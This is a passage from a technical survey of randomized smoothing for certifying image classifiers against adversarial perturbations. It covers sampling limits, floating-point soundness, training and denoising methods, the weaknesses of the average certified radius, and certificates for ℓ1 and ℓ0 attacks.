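| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 | 1.106 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 | 1.145 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 | 1.157 |

Even ten unanimous votes barely certify anything, since 0.001^(1/10) is 0.501, and with nine CERTIFY has to abstain.

The largest radius that can be certified grows very slowly with the number of samples, because the tail of the normal distribution is thin. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000. A radius of 5σ would take 24 million samples, and 6σ about 7 billion.

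This is why published curves of certified accuracy decline gradually and then suddenly drop to zero. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results for σ = 0.5, certified accuracy is 29% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2.0, because the ceiling lies between them at 1.91. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, it is 25% at radius 0.75 and zero at 1.0, with the ceiling at 0.95. The drop comes from the number of samples and does not show that attacks of size 2.0 succeed. The way to certify larger radii with the least computation is to raise σ, which raises the ceiling in proportion but makes the pictures harder to classify.

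### What the certificate promises

The failure probability α applies to each input separately. On the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, α = 0.001 allows up to ten false certificates on average. Dividing α by 10,000 gives 99.9% confidence that all the certificates are correct. This has little effect on the bound when n is large. With 100,000 samples, the largest radius that can be certified falls only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

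The certified accuracies in most publications are therefore approximate, since a few of the certificates behind them may be false. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction. If a share Y/m of m test pictures has a correct class and a sufficient radius, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy on those pictures is at least

(1/(1 − α)) · (Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α)ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)).

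With α and ρ both at 0.001, the correction lowers the 49% measured on 500 ImageNet pictures to 48.0%. On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the correction is about a quarter of a percentage point. Researchers usually leave it out, which seems reasonable when it is this small.

A more practical gap is that the certificate concerns the ideal smoothed classifier g, whose votes can't all be counted, while a deployed system runs PREDICT with a limited number of samples. An attack within the certified radius cannot change g's class, but it may bring the vote close enough to even that PREDICT abstains. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, for instance, a perturbation of length 1.1 can reduce A's share to 55%. PREDICT with 100 samples needs at least 67 votes against 33 to return a class, so it would abstain about 99% of the time.

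More samples reduce this problem, since 10,000 would almost always be enough to identify a winner with 55% of the vote. Cohen and colleagues also suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a comfortable lead. A's share stays above a chosen level q within a distance σ(Φ⁻¹(L) − Φ⁻¹(q)), by the worst-case formula of the previous section. In the worked example with 99,000 votes, the share stays above 80% up to a distance of 0.72, and PREDICT with only 100 samples would return A about 99.9% of the time there. Published radii rarely include such a margin.

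### What certification costs

Each certificate takes 100,100 forward passes (runs of the network on one picture). On a 2018 graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture with a 110-layer network and 110 seconds per ImageNet picture with a 50-layer one. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set at a single noise level takes about a billion passes and 42 hours. For ImageNet, they used a subsample of 500 pictures, which took about 15 hours, because all 50,000 validation pictures would have taken 64 days.

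The obvious saving is to draw fewer samples. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, worked out how much radius this costs. Starting from the approximation for L above, they estimate that the average radius with n samples is a fraction

1 − cz/√n

of its value with unlimited samples. The constant c lies between about 1.64 and 2, depending on how the vote shares are distributed over the test set, and the noise level cancels out. For c = 1.64 and α = 0.001 the fraction is 95% at 10,000 samples, 84% at 1,000 and 49% at 100.

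Their measurements with Cohen and colleagues' networks roughly agree. These are the average radii at σ = 0.5:

| Data set | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.276 | 0.430 | 0.501 |
| ImageNet | 0.326 | 0.602 | 0.734 |

The abstract describes the usual loss as about 20% for a reduction of "one or two orders of magnitude", which is too generous. Across all their noise levels, going from 10,000 samples to 1,000 costs between 13% and 30% of the average radius, and going to 100 costs between 45% and 56%. The lower ceiling also removes the largest radii completely. The confidence, on the other hand, stays the same, because the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for any n. (The version of CERTIFY in Seferis and colleagues does choose the class and count its votes on the same samples, so its failure probability can be up to twice the stated one.)

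The formula also helps one decide when to stop sampling. From a small first sample, one can estimate p_A and predict the radius that 100 times as many samples would give. If even unlimited samples would probably not reach the required radius, there is no point in continuing.

Stopping early because the result already looks good is riskier. If one computes a Clopper–Pearson bound after every thousand samples and stops at the first satisfactory one, the chance that at least one of the bounds is wrong exceeds α. A confidence sequence avoids this problem by providing a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability 1 − α, so one may stop at any time. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) timed a method of this kind that Voráček published in 2024. It took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture and certified 40.9% of pictures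 correctly at radius 0.5, while standard CERTIFY took 9.8 seconds and certified 41.4%. For users who want the full guarantee for each input, this looks like the best trade-off between speed and certified accuracy among the methods here.

### Replacing the samples with a formula

Lin and colleagues' own method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (April 2026), goes much further and almost eliminates the noisy forward passes. It runs the network once on the input without noise and computes how fast the features in the last hidden layer change as the input changes. It treats that change as linear to calculate how Gaussian noise on the input would spread the class scores. It then replaces this spread with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Drawing 100,000 samples from a Dirichlet distribution takes very little computation. The method counts how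 often the leading class has the highest probability in these samples, applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to that count, and uses the result in the usual radius formula.

On a modern data-centre graphics card, the time per picture falls from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, the time for a small CIFAR-10 network falls from 691 to 1.4 seconds.

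Lin and colleagues' argument does not establish their claim that the method preserves formal guarantees. The Clopper–Pearson bound applies to the draws from the Dirichlet distribution, but the radius theorem requires a bound on the votes of the actual network. Their theorem limits the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the Gaussian approximation of the scores, assuming the scores vary little, but nothing limits the difference between that approximation and the network's behaviour on noisy pictures.

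Their results suggest that this difference is very large. With σ = 0.5 and a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, the method reports a certified accuracy of 81.1% at radius 0.5. Because this radius equals σ, it requires a vote share of at least 84%. When Lin and colleagues sampled such a network in the standard way, the correct class reached that share for only 0.8% of the pictures. The corresponding figures on ImageNet are 58.2% and 0.2%. At 100,000 samples the Clopper–Pearson bound is very close to the true share, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. For about 80% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, the certificate is based on a false vote share. The method may be a useful estimate of something, but its radii are not certificates for the smoothed classifier.

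### A guarantee on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, by Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (November 2026), openly gives up part of the guarantee. It replaces the certificate with a proxy, a rule that needs little computation and usually agrees with the certificate. The proxy adds noise to the input once, runs the network once, and approves the prediction if the score of the predicted class exceeds a threshold. The only difficult step is choosing the threshold.

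To choose the proxy's threshold, Zargarbashi and colleagues take between 200 and 500 unlabelled pictures and run the full certificate on each. A prediction with a valid certificate cannot change under attack, so only the pictures that fail certification can lead to a false approval. They then look for the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves those pictures. They want at most 5% of future inputs to be approved even though an attack has changed their class.

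An attack can also make the proxy more likely to approve, so the rate on the unattacked pictures must be below 5%. The worst-case formula for vote shares gives the target rate, Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), where r is the size of the attack. With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.4% at r = 0.5 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. But 500 pictures are too few to establish a rate below about 0.2%, so at r = 0.75 no threshold qualifies and the proxy approves nothing. A variant that draws up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration picture reaches r = 0.75.

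On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the full certificate uses 2,000 forward passes per picture and certifies 70.1% of predictions. The proxy uses 51 passes, 50 of them to choose the class by vote, and approves 56.1%. At radius 0.5, the proxy approves 29.0% and the full certificate certifies 54.7%. One can also run the full certificate on only the predictions the proxy rejects. At radius 0.14, this combination takes 829 passes on average and approves 72.4%, slightly more than the full certificate alone because a few approvals may be false.

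CERTIFY has a failure probability of at most 0.1% on every input, whereas the proxy's 5% error rate is an average over inputs that resemble the calibration pictures. The proxy's rate can be higher for a rare class, and it no longer holds if the kind of picture changes, unless one calibrates again. An attacker who can choose which picture to alter could concentrate on the kinds on which the proxy errs most often. The proxy therefore seems suitable for auditing large data sets, or for deciding which inputs should get the full certificate, but less so where a single false approval would be serious.

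### When the implementation breaks the proof

The proof behind CERTIFY assumes exact arithmetic, truly Gaussian noise, and a base classifier whose output on one noisy copy doesn't depend on earlier copies. But computers store most numbers with limited precision and round the result of every addition. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that this rounding can make a certificate false.

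Rounding can make a certificate wrong. In the simplest example, the input is a single number and the base classifier uses a constant, a = 210/255. It returns class 1 if subtracting a from the input and then adding a back gives exactly the original input, and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it would always return 1. On a computer, the test succeeds essentially every time for noisy copies of a, because the computer made them by adding noise to a. For noisy copies of 0, rounding makes it fail more than half the time. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the standard method certifies class 1 around a to a radius of 1.26, or 1.9 with the Clopper–Pearson bound. But the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at the input 0, which is only 0.82 from a and so inside both radii.

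The radius theorem depends on noisy copies of nearby inputs being hard to tell apart, but here the last digits reveal which input a copy came from. The effect grows with the number of values in a picture, because the last digits of each value give some evidence of the source. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that received certificates of radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, although every one has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest manufacturer could use this method to pass an official robustness test. For the ordinary networks they tested, they found no substantial difference between sound and unsound certificates, so published results are probably close to correct.

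Their repair restricts the noisy picture to whole pixel steps, so the network's input contains no leftover digits from the addition. The program finds the rounded noise for each pixel value by drawing a random integer and comparing it with a table of thresholds computed in advance to high precision. In the example above, the repaired method correctly certifies a radius of 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracies stay within half a percentage point of the old ones.

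Drawing this noise separately for each picture would more than triple the time on CIFAR-10, but drawing it once and reusing it for the whole test set adds less than 1%. The guarantee for each picture still holds, but the correction for a whole test set assumes that failures on different pictures are independent, and with shared noise they are not. Reuse is also safe only if the pictures are chosen without knowledge of the noise. A deployed system needs fresh noise for each query, because an attacker who knew the noise could choose an input to exploit it.

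The source of the random numbers also affects the computed radius. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered a common generator so that the resulting noise was slightly lopsided or had the wrong spread. Changing one bit in every 64 was enough to inflate the certified radius of some pictures many times over, and standard randomness tests with their default settings did not detect the change. Those tests check whether the raw bits look random, while smoothing requires the numbers computed from them to follow a Gaussian distribution. Dahiya and colleagues therefore recommend testing the Gaussian noise itself, on about 100,000 samples and with several tests, since none of the tests they tried reliably caught every alteration.

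## What does the noise cost in accuracy?

The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so doubling the noise level would double every radius if the votes stayed the same. They don't, because stronger noise hides more of the picture and the base classifier makes more mistakes. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet in 2019, training a separate 50-layer network for each noise level. The last five columns give certified accuracy at each radius:

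| Noise level σ | Natural accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

At σ = 1.0 the classifier can certify radii of 2 and 3, which the sampling ceiling rules out at the lower noise levels, but it misclassifies more than half of the images even without an attack. Each noise level is best for some radii, so whoever deploys the system has to decide in advance how large an attack to prepare for, unless σ can vary from input to input.

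### When more noise shrinks the radius

Suppose f gives the winning class 99% of the votes at σ = 0.25, which gives a radius of 0.58. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.5 increases the radius only if the class keeps more than 88% of the votes, and at σ = 1.0 it has to keep more than 72%. For a linear classifier, the vote falls by exactly enough to leave the radius unchanged, as shown earlier. If the decision region curves around the input, the vote falls faster.

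*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) studies such regions. In a simple case, the input is a single number, and f returns class 1 between −1 and 1 and class 2 everywhere else. With 100,000 samples at the input 0, σ = 0.1 gives a radius of 0.38, the largest radius that many samples can certify at that σ. At σ = 0.5, class 1 gets 95% of the votes and the radius is about 0.84. At σ = 1.0, it gets 68% and the radius falls to 0.46. Above σ = 1.48, class 1 gets less than half the votes at 0, where its share is largest, so the smoothed classifier never returns class 1.

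A class can disappear from the smoothed classifier's predictions at a lower noise level σ when the input has more values. Noise on d values has a typical length of σ√d, so if class 1 occupies a ball of radius 1, it disappears when σ is about 1/√d. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, that is 0.018. The decision regions of real networks must extend much further than such a ball in most directions, since they still classify many pictures correctly at σ = 1.0.

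The same rise and fall appears in averages over real pictures. Sun and colleagues measured average certified radii (ACR) of 0.49, 0.56 and 0.53 on CIFAR-10 at noise levels (σ) of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. On ImageNet the average was still rising at σ = 1.0, probably in part because the pictures are larger. Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging each block of two by two pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise. A classifier for small pictures can therefore handle pictures of twice the width and height at twice the noise, and certify twice the radius. The gain is smaller than the doubled radius suggests, because a change of the same strength per pixel is also twice as long in the larger picture, which has four times as many values.

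### Training for the vote

An ordinary network has not been trained on images with this much noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise on an ImageNet picture has an ℓ2 length of about 194, hundreds of times the radii it certifies. The standard remedy is Gaussian augmentation, which adds fresh noise to every training picture at every step and keeps the correct label. Training then minimises the average of −log F_y(x + η), where F_y is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class y. The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so lowering this loss raises a lower bound on the average of F_y over the noise, which is a smooth substitute for the vote share. Cohen and colleagues found that the training noise should match the σ used for certification, and that too little noise does more harm than too much.

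Cohen and colleagues trained only with Gaussian augmentation and suspected that it could be improved on. In 2019, Salman and colleagues applied adversarial training to the smoothed classifier, a method called SmoothAdv. An attack can't use the gradient of a vote count, because a tiny change to the picture usually changes no votes. SmoothAdv therefore averages F over several noisy copies and searches for the perturbation that most reduces this average for the correct class. It then trains the network on noisy copies of the perturbed picture. The search needs extra passes through the network at every training step.

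MACER, by Zhai and colleagues, trains the network to increase the certified radius directly, without using adversarial attacks. It makes the radius differentiable by putting average probabilities into the formula instead of vote shares. Training is much faster than with SmoothAdv, though a CIFAR-10 network still took 62 hours.

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, started from a simpler observation. If a network gave the same output on every noisy copy of a picture, p_A would be 1. They add a penalty for disagreement between m noisy copies:

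L = (1/m) Σᵢ [CE(F(x + ηᵢ), y) + λ CE(F(x + ηᵢ), F̂(x))].

Here F̂(x) is the average output over the copies, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the first argument gives high probability to the classes favoured by the second. If there are two classes and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.5 on another, the penalty is 0.73. If it gave 0.7 on both, the average would be the same, but the penalty would fall to 0.61 and both votes would be safely for "cat". The penalty ignores the correct label, so it can also be low when the network makes the same mistake on every copy, and the first term of the loss has to prevent this.

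Two copies per picture are enough, and one of Jeong and Shin's CIFAR-10 networks was more robust than those from the other methods they tested after 2.7 times faster training. Sun and colleagues later certified networks from all four methods on CIFAR-10. These are their results at σ = 0.5:

| Training | ACR | Natural accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
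| Gaussian augmentation | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% |

All three newer methods at least double certified accuracy at radius 1.5, but they also have lower natural accuracy, so the trade-off remains. They misclassify more pictures in exchange for certifying larger radii on others.

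### Ensembles

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses several networks as a single base classifier. This helps because of its effect on the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest rival score. Noise makes the margin vary from copy to copy, and the network votes correctly whenever the margin is positive. If the margin is roughly normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, then p_A is about Φ(μ/s) and the radius is about σμ/s.

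Averaging the scores of k similar networks leaves the mean margin μ about the same but reduces its variance from s² to s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), where ρ is the correlation between the networks' margins under the same noise. With μ = s, a single network gets 84% of the votes right. Five networks with a correlation of 0.7 get 87% right, and the certified radius grows by 15%. More networks would help little, because averaging cannot remove the variation they share.

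Horváth and colleagues report that ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% higher than the best single member, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The largest improvements were on images near the decision boundary. The drawback is that an ensemble of five needs five times as many forward passes per certificate.

### Removing the noise first

Each of these remedies requires training networks for noisy pictures. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier, which it leaves unchanged. The classifier's label for each denoised copy counts as one vote. The radius theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies to the denoiser and classifier together. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise, which is much easier than detecting or removing the attack.

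A denoiser trained only to minimise the mean squared error between its output and the clean picture can lose the details that identify the picture's class, even if its output is close to the original pixel by pixel. Salman and colleagues therefore also used a stability loss, which penalises the denoiser when the classifier's prediction on the denoised picture differs from its prediction on the clean one. This gave higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The stability loss requires gradients from the classifier, but when only the classifier's outputs were available, they could train the denoiser using other pretrained networks instead. They also used this method to certify commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai without access to the networks.

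On ImageNet at radius 0.5, an ordinary 50-layer network reached a certified accuracy of 4% without a denoiser and 33% with one. In the same comparison, the same kind of network trained on noisy pictures reached 52%. Denoised smoothing was convenient, but its certified accuracy was well below that of noise training until better denoisers became available.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, took the denoiser from a diffusion model, a kind of network that people normally use to generate pictures. During training, the program mixes a clean picture x with Gaussian noise,

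x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where ε has standard deviation 1 in each value and α_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the time step t increases. The network learns to estimate the noise, and therefore the clean picture, from x_t and t.

Smoothing produces x + η instead, with noise of standard deviation σ and no shrinking of the picture. To convert it, multiply by √α_t. The picture then has the right scale, and the noise has variance α_tσ². This must equal 1 − α_t, so

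σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, or α_t = 1/(1 + σ²).

The program looks up the time step with this α_t and runs the denoiser at that step. Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 becomes 1.0 in the formula. This gives α_t = ½, and the program multiplies the noisy picture by 0.71 before denoising it. The same diffusion model works for every σ, whereas Salman and colleagues had to train a separate denoiser for each noise level.

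A diffusion model generates a picture in hundreds of small steps, each of which removes some noise and adds a little back. Carlini and colleagues instead run the network once and use its direct estimate of the clean picture, which is blurry but mostly faithful. Running all the steps gives sharper pictures, but the model tends to invent details, which can belong to a different class. The randomness of the steps seems to be at least partly responsible, because a sampler that adds no fresh noise did better than the single step. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, it raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy on denoised pictures from 36% to 54%, though it runs the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which tests a multi-step method on ImageNet, also attributes part of the difficulty to the variance that additional steps introduce.

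Diffusion models also benefit from training on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained one denoiser only on noise of σ = 0.5 and another on the full range. At σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of the pictures cleaned by the first denoiser and 72.3% of those cleaned by the second.

The ImageNet system combined a public diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a public classifier with 305 million, without further training of either. The classifier alone is 88.6% accurate on clean pictures. With smoothing, accuracy on clean pictures was 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0, so the noise lowered accuracy by about 6, 12 and 29 percentage points. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 71.1%, compared with 57% for the best earlier methods.

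Part of this improvement came from a larger classifier and more training data. A test on CIFAR-10 gives a rough idea of how much. At radius 0.5, a classifier pretrained on a larger collection of pictures reached 63.0%, and a smaller one trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7%. Fine-tuning the smaller one on denoised pictures made up for the missing data, raising it to 63.8%.

The method did less well at large radii. At radius 3.0 on ImageNet it certified 13.1% of pictures, while DRT, an earlier way of training ensembles, had certified 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under very strong noise even a single denoising step fills in features of the wrong class.

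### The highest certified accuracies

Later work kept the diffusion model and adapted the classifier to it. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a little noise back to each denoised picture and takes a vote over the predictions of a classifier trained for smoothing. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) examines the denoiser's errors. If the denoiser estimates the noise ε as ε̂, the denoised picture is x + σ(ε − ε̂), which is the clean picture x plus an error multiplied by σ. The classifier's original training did not include such errors.

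Carlini and colleagues had fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 classifiers on denoised pictures with random noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues choose the noise to be difficult. They draw it at random, move it one step in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, denoise the picture and train on the result. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet for the main remedies, using the best σ for each radius:

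| Remedy | Source | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| MACER | Zhai and colleagues | 57% | 43% | 31% | 25% | 14% |
| Consistency | Jeong and Shin | 50% | 44% | 34% | 24% | 17% |
| Ensembles | Horváth and colleagues | 57% | 45% | 38% | 29% | 21% |
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary classifier | Carlini and colleagues | 71% | 54% | 38% | 30% | 13% |
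| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned on difficult noise | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The 2025 figures are the highest at every radius, but they come from only 100 test pictures. The standard error of the 74% is about four percentage points, so the lead over Carlini and colleagues at radius 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The 18-point lead at radius 1.5 is too large to be due to chance. Hedayatnia and colleagues also tested the simpler variants with their own, smaller classifier. At radius 1.5 it reached 40% without fine-tuning, 49% after fine-tuning on random noise and 56% after fine-tuning on difficult noise. Much of the improvement therefore comes from fine-tuning the classifier on denoised pictures, even when the noise is random.

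Natural accuracy at σ = 1.0 also rose, from 44% in 2019 to 68%, so the same noise now reduces accuracy much less. The improvement comes from base classifiers that recognise more pictures under the noise; the radius formula has not changed.

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, add noise inside a network whose layers have limited Lipschitz constants, and report 55.6% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. This figure may be listed under the wrong radius. Their baseline row for ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5 closely matches Cohen and colleagues' results for radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but lists them under 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the other rows have the same shift, the true figure at radius 0.5 would be 63.9%. Both figures are below the diffusion results.

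### Is the average certified radius a good score?

Researchers designed many of the training methods above to achieve the highest ACR. Sun and colleagues argue that this led the field to focus on pictures that were already easy. The radius grows so steeply as p_A approaches 1 that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on one picture adds about as much to the ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. Raising it from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing. Yet the increase from 0 to 0.76 turns a wrong prediction into a correct and certified one, while the picture at 0.99 was already correctly classified and certified.

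They illustrate the problem with two classifiers on a test set with two equally common classes, at σ = 1. One classifier always returns the same class, so it is wrong on half the inputs. The other is right on every input, with p_A = 0.9. Their average certified radii depend on the number of samples:

| Samples per input | Always the same class | Right on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
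| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of samples increases, and beyond 200 samples the useless classifier always scores higher than the classifier that makes no mistakes. At the usual 100,000 samples, the useless classifier would score about 1.90 and the other 1.26.

An extreme example like this doesn't show that real training methods have the same fault, so Sun and colleagues looked at the distribution of p_A on CIFAR-10. Compared with Gaussian augmentation, the methods with a higher ACR left more pictures with p_A near 1 and more with p_A near 0. The strongest earlier method, CAT-RS, had an ACR of 0.757 at σ = 0.5 but a natural accuracy of only 62.3%, compared with 68.7% for Gaussian augmentation. They also used the size of each picture's gradient to compare how strongly it influenced the trained network's parameters. An easy picture (p_A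 above ½) had about half as much influence as a hard one under Gaussian augmentation, but more than four times as much under CAT-RS.

They then tried to raise ACR by deliberately neglecting hard pictures. Starting from Gaussian augmentation, they dropped the training pictures with low p_A partway through and showed the network the pictures with large radii more often. For the easy pictures, they also searched for noise of the usual length that made the network fail. This simple method had a higher ACR on CIFAR-10 than every earlier method they compared, with 0.760 at σ = 0.5 and 0.844 at σ = 1.0. On ImageNet, it reproduced 85% to 97% of the improvement over Gaussian augmentation from years of work.

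The experiment shows convincingly that a high ACR does not require robustness across the whole data set, but it is weaker evidence that neglecting hard pictures does much damage. When Sun and colleagues only dropped the hard pictures, natural accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 68.4%, almost the same as with Gaussian augmentation, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 45.7% to 49.5%. The network would apparently have failed on most of the dropped pictures anyway. At σ = 1.0, natural accuracy fell more clearly, from 51.5% to 46.8%.

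Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress, because certified accuracy at large radii went up. For someone who expects large attacks, that may be worth losing a few points of natural accuracy. But they object that a single average, the average certified radius (ACR), can't distinguish this tradeoff from a bad one. Their example is a face-recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns to recognise certain people. Of ten publications between 2020 and 2024 that announced a new best result with a modified network, seven relied on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

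Instead of ACR, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, as in the ImageNet table above. If the number of samples may vary, they recommend publishing the whole distribution of p_A. One classifier is then clearly better than another if, for every threshold from ½ to 1, a larger share of its inputs has p_A above the threshold. Hedayatnia and colleagues still reported ACR in September 2025, but their case doesn't depend on it, because their method has higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than both simpler variants at every radius they list.

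## Where do the radius formulas run out?

The Gaussian formula limits the ℓ2 size of a perturbation, but stickers and lighting changes are small in other measures. Other kinds of noise give useful guarantees for ℓ1 and ℓ0. For ℓ∞, the measure researchers most often use for attacks on images, no known noise does much better than Gaussian, and the certified radius is very small for large images.

### Noise for ℓ1 and ℓ0

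Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, collect radius formulas for many kinds of noise. Two of them matter most for ℓ1. Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−|z|/λ) in each coordinate, where λ sets its width. Shifting the input by δ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(‖δ‖₁/λ), where ‖δ‖₁ is the ℓ1 size of δ. The share of votes against the winning class can therefore grow by at most this factor, and the winner is safe while that share stays below ½:

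R = λ ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))).

Uniform noise adds a random number between −λ and λ to each value, so the noisy copies fill a cube around the input. Shifting the cube by δ moves at most a share ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of it outside its old position. The top-class probability can fall by no more than that, which gives

R = 2λ(p_A − ½).

Gaussian noise also certifies its usual radius in ℓ1, because the ℓ2 size of a perturbation never exceeds its ℓ1 size. This table compares the ℓ1 radii when all three kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 0.5:

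| Top-class probability p_A | Laplace | Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 1.38 | 1.16 | 0.85 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is close, but that radius can never exceed λ, which is 0.87 here. Yang and colleagues prove that for inputs that are only just classified correctly, the best noise against ℓ1 attacks has a density constant on the surfaces of cubes, as uniform noise does. Uniform noise also did best in their experiments, where they could choose a larger λ for larger radii. On ImageNet, it certified 49% of pictures at an ℓ1 radius of 1 and 25% at a radius of 4, compared with 40% and 14% for Laplace noise.

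Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, removed the sampling error. For each pixel value, they draw a threshold between 0 and 2λ and tell the classifier only whether the value is above or below it. A threshold above 1 reveals nothing about the value. An attack on that value has an effect only if the threshold falls between the old value and the new one, which happens with probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). Adding up these probabilities gives the same limit as for uniform noise. The sum is valid even if the thresholds depend on one another, so a single random number can set all of them. Image files have 255 steps per value, so with λ = 1 there are only 510 cases, few enough to run them all and count the votes exactly. These certificates hold with certainty, and their radii were substantially larger than those from uniform noise.

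For ℓ0, where the attacker may change a few pixels by any amount, the method is random ablation. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, show the base classifier only k randomly chosen pixels out of d and hide the rest. If an attacker changes ρ pixels, the classifier sees at least one of them with probability

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k),

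where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. In all other cases its vote is the same as before the attack, so the prediction is safe if p_A − Δ > ½. The handwritten digits of the MNIST data set have 784 pixels. With k = 45 and ρ = 8, Δ is 0.378, so the winner needs more than 87.8% of the votes. Even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than 11 pixels.

Levine and Feizi's classifier was right on about 97% of MNIST digits at k = 45, and its median certificate was 8 pixels. On ImageNet the median was 16 pixels, counting all three colour values of a pixel as one. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) presents a deterministic method whose certificates on MNIST are better than those of random ablation at most radii, but worse at small radii.

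For noise without a known formula, *UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) searches numerically for the smallest perturbation that could change the vote. The search works for any continuous noise and any of these measures, takes less than ten seconds per picture, and closely reproduces the known formulas. But its results are approximations, because the reported radius is too large if the search misses the smallest perturbation.

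### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε changes each of the d values by at most ε. Its squared ℓ2 length is the sum of d squares, each at most ε², so its length is at most ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore covers every ℓ∞ perturbation with

ε < R/√d.

This is what an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is worth:

| Data set | Values d | √d | ℓ∞ radius | In steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
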